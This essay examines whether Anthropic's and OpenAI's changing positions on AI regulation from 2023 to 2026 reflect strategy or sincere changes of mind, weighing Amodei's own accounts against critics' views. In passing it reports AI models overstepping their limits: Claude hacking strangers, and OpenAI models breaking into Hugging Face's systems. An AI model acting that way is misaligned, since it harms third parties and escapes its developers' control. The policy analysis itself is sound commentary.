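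Amodei admits in the same post that Anthropic is not free of bias, but asks critics not to attribute every disagreement to its corporate interests. He argues that training and releasing models has taught the company how a law would work in practice, including which perverse incentives it might create. That is probably true, and it is also why lawmakers find the company's advice hard to check. To tell practical experience from self-interest, they would need their own technical staff and experts without industry funding, both of which Wei and colleagues recommended in 2024.

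## Were the changes political strategy or honest changes of mind?

Anthropic's changes were probably both, but in different years. Its retreat from mandatory testing in 2024 followed new experience with its own safety policy, so an honest change of mind is plausible. Its modest requests in 2025 followed a change of government, and Amodei now more or less admits that politics shaped them. Altman has cited much less evidence for turning against licensing, and the one condition he stated in advance should have made him favor it more.

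### Amodei's version of the fight over SB 1047

Amodei gave his fullest defence in a long post on X in early December 2026, which 凤凰网科技 translated into Chinese. He was replying to an AI safety advocate, unnamed in the translation, who had written that Anthropic acted inconsistently and doubted that it would back strong laws.

He called SB 1047 a formative experience. He wrote that anyone reading social media in 2024 would have thought the bill very likely to pass. He and his colleagues soon concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company became neutral or supportive. He did not yet consider Anthropic, which had about 500 employees, a large company. He and his colleagues also found that the large companies hated this bill far more than most legislation. He is fairly sure that the original bill never had a chance.

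He therefore looked for a compromise. For several weeks he spent many hours a day on the bill, rereading it himself because Claude could not yet help much. He asked other companies what worried them, read sceptics such as the policy writer Dean Ball, and studied how laws had worked in other industries. He also read public choice theory, the economics of self-interest in government, to see whether the concerns about regulatory capture had merit. He decided that capture was real in some industries but that the way critics applied the idea to AI made almost no sense.

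Amodei says he then drafted several alternative designs for the bill, discussed them with Wiener's team, and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic also tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition, and he thinks this nearly succeeded. But the other companies still found the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic would not have considered a weaker bill worth supporting. He sent Newsom the August letter, which he now describes as cautious support, and phoned him to repeat the message.

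The investor's threats came from the side he expected, but he was more surprised when AI safety advocates attacked Anthropic too. He thinks many of them did not understand how weak the bill's position was, and his impression is that they pushed for too strong a bill and turned it into a fight between camps on social media. He believes this unintentionally strengthened a lasting coalition against regulation, which did much to shape the politics of 2025 and 2026.

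### His version of 2025 and 2026

Amodei wrote that Anthropic was mostly on the defensive in those two years because it had to be. It fought the worst attempts at preemption, funded opposition to the Leading the Future network, and helped pass some state laws so that stronger ones could follow. Most of this work was private. For every opinion piece he published, he wrote, many similar efforts took up his time.

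Amodei rejects the charge that Anthropic settled for a weak law in SB 53. He says Anthropic wrote a stronger draft early on, which Wiener's team used as one of their sources, but Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral. He credits the law with letting Anthropic push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and says Anthropic played a key part in Illinois.

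He wrote that by mid-2026 AI had advanced and politics had changed enough for Anthropic to ask for tests, audits and a power to block releases. He stressed that nobody had pressed the company to ask for these measures and that no other large AI company had asked for them earlier.

| Amodei's claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom would veto SB 1047 unless a large company was at least neutral | OpenAI, Google and Meta resisted the bill, and Newsom vetoed it | Newsom gave other reasons |
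| He helped write the amendments | Anthropic's July 2024 letter proposed them; his personal part rests on his word | None known |
| Anthropic nearly won over the industry | His word | A business coalition wrote that the amendments left most of its concerns unaddressed |
| An investor threatened Anthropic | His word | None known |
| Overreach by advocates helped create a lasting coalition against regulation | He made a related complaint in August 2024 | The coalition's backers had reasons of their own |
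| Anthropic wanted a stronger SB 53 | His word, in October and December 2026 | Its public proposals in 2025 asked for disclosure |
| Nobody pressed Anthropic to ask for binding tests in 2026 | No known demand from a rival or legislature | OpenAI had proposed compulsory testing eight days earlier |

### Which parts of the account hold up?

Amodei's claim about the veto cannot be tested, but his own condition makes the compromise look unlikely to have succeeded. If Anthropic was too small for its letter to save the bill, the compromise depended on winning over a larger company. Anthropic and the business coalition wanted opposite things on liability. Musk endorsed the bill and Newsom still vetoed it, though Amodei could reply that xAI was also too young to count as large.

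Anthropic had already made his complaint about the advocates in its August 2024 letter to Newsom, so it was not an excuse invented later. Anthropic wrote that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters "underrated this issue until very late in the process", meaning the collateral damage that burdensome or illogical rules could do. Saying that this mistake produced the opposition of 2025 is a much larger claim. Leading the Future started almost a year after the veto and targeted the sponsor of a New York bill, and OpenAI complained to the White House about hundreds of state bills. Investors with billions of dollars in AI would probably have organised against state laws even if nobody had written SB 1047.

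Some critics describe 2024 very differently. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a long essay about Anthropic, presents the company as systematically trying to weaken or kill strong rules while publicly appearing to support them. It links Anthropic's request to drop identity checks on cloud customers to the interests of Amazon, a cloud provider that had invested in the company. Amazon's interests are a plausible motive for that request, but they do not explain the rest of the letter.

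Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic "publicly opposed" SB 1047 and then endorsed a far weaker bill. "Opposed" is too strong, because Anthropic had promised to support SB 1047 if the committee made the changes the company wanted. Amodei's phrase "cautious support" overstates his enthusiasm, since he told Newsom he was not certain the bill's benefits outweighed its costs, and in a footnote to his June 2026 essay he recalled having "mixed feelings" about it.

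The stronger draft of SB 53 matters most for judging his sincerity. He mentioned it in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, in which he wrote that Anthropic was "not the limiting factor" in how strong the law became (quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, 2026). If the draft required audits or tests, Anthropic was asking for more in private than in its July 2025 transparency framework, which would suggest that its modest public requests were tactical. It would also contradict Amodei's claim that the company argues for exactly what it publishes, in every setting. If the draft was only a stricter disclosure law, there is no contradiction, but also no sign that he still wanted tests. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the draft.

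His claim about later state bills has better support. The Information reported that Anthropic split with other large technology companies over independent evaluators in Massachusetts, so Anthropic did push for more than SB 53 in at least one state.

Anthropic was first in June 2026 only in a limited sense. OpenAI's plan of 2 June already included compulsory testing before release, although it left the final decision to the developer. Anthropic's addition was the power to block a release, which had a precedent in the licence Altman proposed in 2023. The whole industry was also under pressure, though perhaps nobody pressed Anthropic in particular. Amodei wrote in June of a "remarkable public backlash against unregulated approaches to AI".

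### Testing before release, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's record on one question, whether the law should require tests before a company releases a model, is long enough to compare the explanations.

| Date | What Anthropic wanted | Danger it described | Political setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July 2023 | Outside testing before release, and tests a model must pass | AI might supply all the missing steps for a biological weapon in two to three years | Interested senators, no bill |
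| July and August 2024 | Each company chooses its own tests | Serious misuse possible in one to three years | A willing California legislature, an undecided governor |
| July 2025 | Companies publish how they test | The time for preventing the risks was "closing fast", as it had put it in October 2024 | A White House hostile to regulation; Congress had just debated blocking state laws |
| June 2026 | Tests by outsiders, with a government power to block release | A model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities | Public backlash and more receptive lawmakers |

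Anthropic described the danger as closer or more serious at each step, but the policies it asked for became weaker before they became stronger. Growing fear of AI alone cannot explain that pattern. Anthropic must also have changed its mind about whether mandatory tests would work, which policies it could get adopted, or what it was willing to give up.

In 2024 Anthropic offered a reason based on new evidence from its trouble applying its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei could honestly have learned from this that safety tests are harder to specify than he had thought when he testified.

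He still supported some outside scrutiny. In the August letter, Anthropic listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable, and thought that California's audits, if done well, could lead to "a well-functioning audit ecosystem". Anthropic mainly objected to officials deciding what counts as safe. Even in June 2023 it had wanted mandatory outside testing to wait until enough good testers existed. Its position therefore changed less on who should test models than on who should set the standard they must meet.

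Political strategy explains the 2024 retreat less well, because the legislature was willing to pass a stricter bill than Anthropic wanted. The strategic explanation works only if Amodei foresaw the veto, as he now says he did. Anthropic wrote at the time that dropping side issues would broaden support, which is consistent with his account but is a much weaker claim than predicting a veto.

A less flattering possibility is that the 2023 request was easy to make. No bill existed that July, so calling for strict tests committed Anthropic to nothing. A year later there was a bill whose clauses could have bound the company, and it may have discovered its doubts only when it had to consider how those clauses could be used against it in court. Saunders and Kokotajlo made this criticism of Altman, and it applies to Amodei too, though he at least gave specific reasons.

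Strategy explains the 2025 proposals better than it explains the other changes. Anthropic argued that methods of evaluating models go out of date within months, but it had already made that argument in 2024, and the argument does not explain why the proposals left out liability. Amodei had told Newsom that disclosure alone would not be enough. Nothing Anthropic published in the following year showed that he had been wrong, but the government in Washington had changed.

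Both explanations fit the return to mandatory tests in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was new, specific evidence, but it came from Anthropic's own work rather than from the legally required disclosures that Amodei had expected to guide lawmakers. SB 53 had been in force for only five months when he decided that the evidence was sufficient. Politics had become more favourable at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show whether the evidence or the politics mattered more.

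Amodei's 2024 forecast that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years also suggests that his change of mind was honest. Someone who had given up on strict rules for commercial reasons could have made the same forecast to sound reasonable, but would have had a strong incentive to drop it later.

Amodei's two recent accounts emphasise different reasons for the earlier caution. The reasons are compatible, but each time he stressed the one that his audience would find easier to accept. In June 2026, when he was asking lawmakers for new powers, he wrote that uncertainty about the risks had made good policies hard to design "even if there had been the will to act". That implies he would have considered the 2026 rules premature in 2024 and would not have asked even a friendly legislature for them. In December he was answering an advocate who suspected Anthropic of weakness, and he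 wrote mostly about political constraints: vetoes, coalitions and what could pass.

### Altman and the same questions

Altman also moved from supporting strict rules to supporting lenient ones, and then partly back. He had proposed a licence as a way to prevent a catastrophe. The European delays he cited in 2025 are evidence that requiring approval can slow companies down, but they don't show whether a licence would prevent a catastrophe.

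Altman had also attached a condition to his licensing proposal, which he meant to apply as AI approached AGI. By May 2025 he thought AGI was only a few years away, yet he had turned against licensing. He may have concluded that it would not work, but he did not explain why he changed his position.

OpenAI had better evidence for its later moves, because it asked California for stricter rules only after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. But the incident cannot explain OpenAI's proposal for compulsory federal tests, which the company had published a month earlier.

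Altman's positions have also tended to suit his audience. He proposed a licence to senators who wanted regulation, but rejected prior approval when speaking to a chairman who did not want regulation. In September 2026, within hours of Amodei's call to slow down, he wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Two days later Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) pointed out on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had endorsed. A few days' silence is weak evidence, and OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act the day after Trump's remark. But Altman's quick agreement did not require him to give anything up at the time.

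A change in policy position can only be strategic if the goal stays the same while the tactics change. Anthropic's goal may have been the strongest safety law that could pass. It is hard to find a comparable goal for Altman, because a licence that an agency can revoke would not achieve the same result as a test that a model can fail without consequence.

### The Pentagon dispute

Outsiders who cannot judge a company's sincerity from its words can look at what it gives up. Anthropic's most conspicuous sacrifice came in early 2026. The Pentagon, which had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted permission to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI reached its own agreement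 with the Pentagon. In March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. This put pressure on other defence contractors to drop Claude, and Anthropic sued.

Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by changing a contract, so the dispute is strong evidence that it will sometimes refuse money and accept a powerful enemy. It is weaker evidence about the policy changes, because the dispute was about how the government used AI, not how it regulated AI. Amodei has since proposed laws on the same subjects. In his June essay, he called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing and an end to bulk analysis of Americans' data bought from private companies. He accepted that such weapons may be necessary against foreign enemies.

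Three months after the Pentagon blacklisted his company, Amodei proposed that the federal government should be able to block the release of AI models. He wanted protections against political favouritism, but he was still offering new power to an administration that had just used its existing power against him. The timing suggests that he was not concerned only with his company's freedom.

### Other costs of Anthropic's positions

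In his December post, Amodei said parts of the government were hostile to Anthropic partly because it had fought for state laws. Sacks's attacks support this. As late as August 2026, he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But officials gave other reasons for the measures that hurt Anthropic most, the Pentagon's label and the restrictions on Fable 5.

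Anthropic also tried to limit the political damage. In his October 2025 answer to Sacks, Amodei pointed to the company's public praise for Trump's executive orders and to his meeting with the president at an energy summit in Pennsylvania, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). 404 Media described the statement as "clearly designed to calm investors". But Amodei did not withdraw his support for SB 53, even though doing so would have been the simplest way to calm investors and the White House.

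In his October 2026 reply to Calvin, Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety over the previous year. Besides SB 53, the Pentagon dispute and Anthropic's Chinese-owned customers, he named strict safeguards against biological misuse, a delay to Mythos, and a gift of 5 percent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, in ways the public cannot always see.

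Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents where Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later backed away from the letter. Amodei called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business and agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

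Only some entries on either list bear on the companies' policy positions. Delaying a model shows caution about that model and signing a computing deal shows ambition, but neither explains why Anthropic stopped asking California for mandatory tests. The relevant sacrifices are those Anthropic made for a position on regulation, chiefly by supporting SB 53 when the White House was attacking state laws and by proposing a power to block releases in 2026.

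### When a sacrifice pays for itself

A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if a company that cared solely about profit would not have made it. The whole Pentagon agreement was worth less than 3 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2025, so Anthropic would have made up the loss if its refusal impressed enough customers to raise a year's sales by 3 percent. Claude did rise to the top of Apple's chart of free apps within days of Trump's order. Anthropic could not have counted on this, and the supply chain label threatened far more business than the agreement was worth, so the refusal was still risky. But it is weaker evidence of sincerity the more Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for principle.

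In November, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce, and many of them worry about safety. For a company competing to hire them, the benefits of supporting regulation may outweigh the drawbacks.

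Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want to fit in there. If he is right, the company's reputation for safety attracts fewer people than Amodei thinks. Its sacrifices would then be better evidence of sincerity than they seem, because they help less with recruiting. Nobody outside the company has the figures to check whether he is right.

Critics also point to sacrifices that Anthropic did not make. Karpf (2026) observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the speed of AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei could defend the listing as he defended taking money from the Gulf, by arguing that it was necessary to stay at the frontier, but it is just as hard here to set a limit on what that argument would justify.

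### Mixed motives

Karpf thinks that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and that Amodei can't quite see this. Karpf may be too sure about the first point, since a law that slowed every developer equally could serve both. But his second point raises a possibility that the record can't rule out. People with a lot to gain from a belief tend to find arguments for it and then hold it honestly. Someone who had deceived himself this way would cite evidence, defend his view in private and even make sacrifices for it, just as someone with better reasons would.

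Anthropic's belief that it must stay at the frontier is the obvious place to look for self-deception, because so much else depends on it. Calvin's list included the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted in October that Anthropic could have handled this better, and by Mowshowitz's reading he conceded in November that a company can also encourage good practices from second place. The concession is to his credit, but it removes part of the argument for staying ahead, and Anthropic has not suggested that it would accept second place.

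Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting the development of superintelligence, judges sincerity by how plainly people talk about the danger. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone, on the grounds that others would build it less safely, takes on a duty to do everything possible to change those circumstances. He complains that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and that the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That same month, Amodei had published his call to slow the whole industry down. Amodei may think a small chance of disaster is reason enough to slow down, or he may speak more softly on television than in essays for people who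 already share his worries.

One sign of motivated reasoning is requiring stronger evidence for inconvenient conclusions than for convenient ones. In 2024, problems with a single internal policy were enough to persuade Anthropic that the state should not judge its safety tests. The company was persuaded that someone should judge them only in 2026, by a model that could break into every major operating system. There is a respectable reason for this difference, since a bad law is harder to correct than the absence of one. But Anthropic wanted strong evidence of danger before a law was passed, and it was willing to build its next model on much weaker evidence of safety.
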